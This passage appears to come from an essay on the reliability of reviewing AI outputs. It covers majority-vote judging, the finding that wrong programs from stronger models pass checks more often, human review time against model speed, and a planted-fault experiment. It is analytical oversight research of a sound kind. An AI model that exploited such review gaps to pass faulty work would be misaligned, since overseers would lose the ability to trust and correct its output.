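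A majority vote can make approval less reliable than a single judge's decision. Suppose half of all proposals are correct, and each judge accepts a correct one 90% of the time. Half of the wrong proposals are plausible, and each judge accepts these 70% of the time and the other wrong ones 10% of the time. With one judge, 69% of accepted proposals are correct. With a very large panel, the majority accepts all of the correct proposals and all of the plausible wrong ones, so only 67% of accepted proposals are correct. Iyengar finds that real judges meet the condition for such a loss on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

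On three programming benchmarks, incorrect programs written by more capable models passed the checks more often than those written by weaker models. This is the most relevant result for a planner stronger than its reviewer. A program that has to work on every input resembles a conformant plan, and testing it on some inputs resembles simulating a plan from some initial states. A likely explanation for the result is that a better programmer removes the common failures first, so the remaining ones are rare and tests tend to miss them.

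This matters for the third premise of the argument for review, that checking is easier for the plans a planner submits. In these experiments, wrong answers from a better generator were harder to catch, even though nothing required a model to deceive anyone. But a better generator produces fewer wrong answers, so a larger share of what passes may still be correct. When a checker gives scores instead of a verdict, Iyengar traces the effect to the choice of cut-off. A reviewer could then require a higher score from a stronger generator, but would first need labelled examples to set the cut-off.

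### How long people take

The mathematicians who judged the answers for Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 hours on an initial assessment and three rounds of review. That is about two and a half hours per answer, or 16 minutes per step. If the four passes took equally long, each took nearly 40 minutes per answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most about 15 minutes to write a solution.

So even a single reading probably took people longer than the model took to produce the answer, although most of the readers had advanced training and all had the official solutions. This comparison doesn't show how long the same people would have needed to solve the problems, but it does determine whether human reviewers can keep up with a machine. At 40 minutes per answer, one person could read 12 answers in an eight-hour day. A model that took 15 minutes per answer could write 96 in 24 hours, and running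 more copies would increase the number further.

The same difference in speed could affect software teams. Suppose a team starts using AI to write code, and the number of changes it has to review doubles while the share it later has to undo stays the same.

If the total time for review didn't grow, each change got less than half as much attention as before. The flat rates could mean that reviewers coped well. They could also mean that reviewers missed more faults in code that had fewer of them, or that nobody has found the additional faults yet. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a fault that shows up in one case in a million could stay in the code for years without affecting the figures.

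An experiment with known faults would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give reviewers a mixture of valid plans and plans with deliberately added faults, and vary the reviewers' time and tools. Some faults would cause failure from half of the initial states and others from only one. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 plans with one kind of fault, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The experiment needs valid plans because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.
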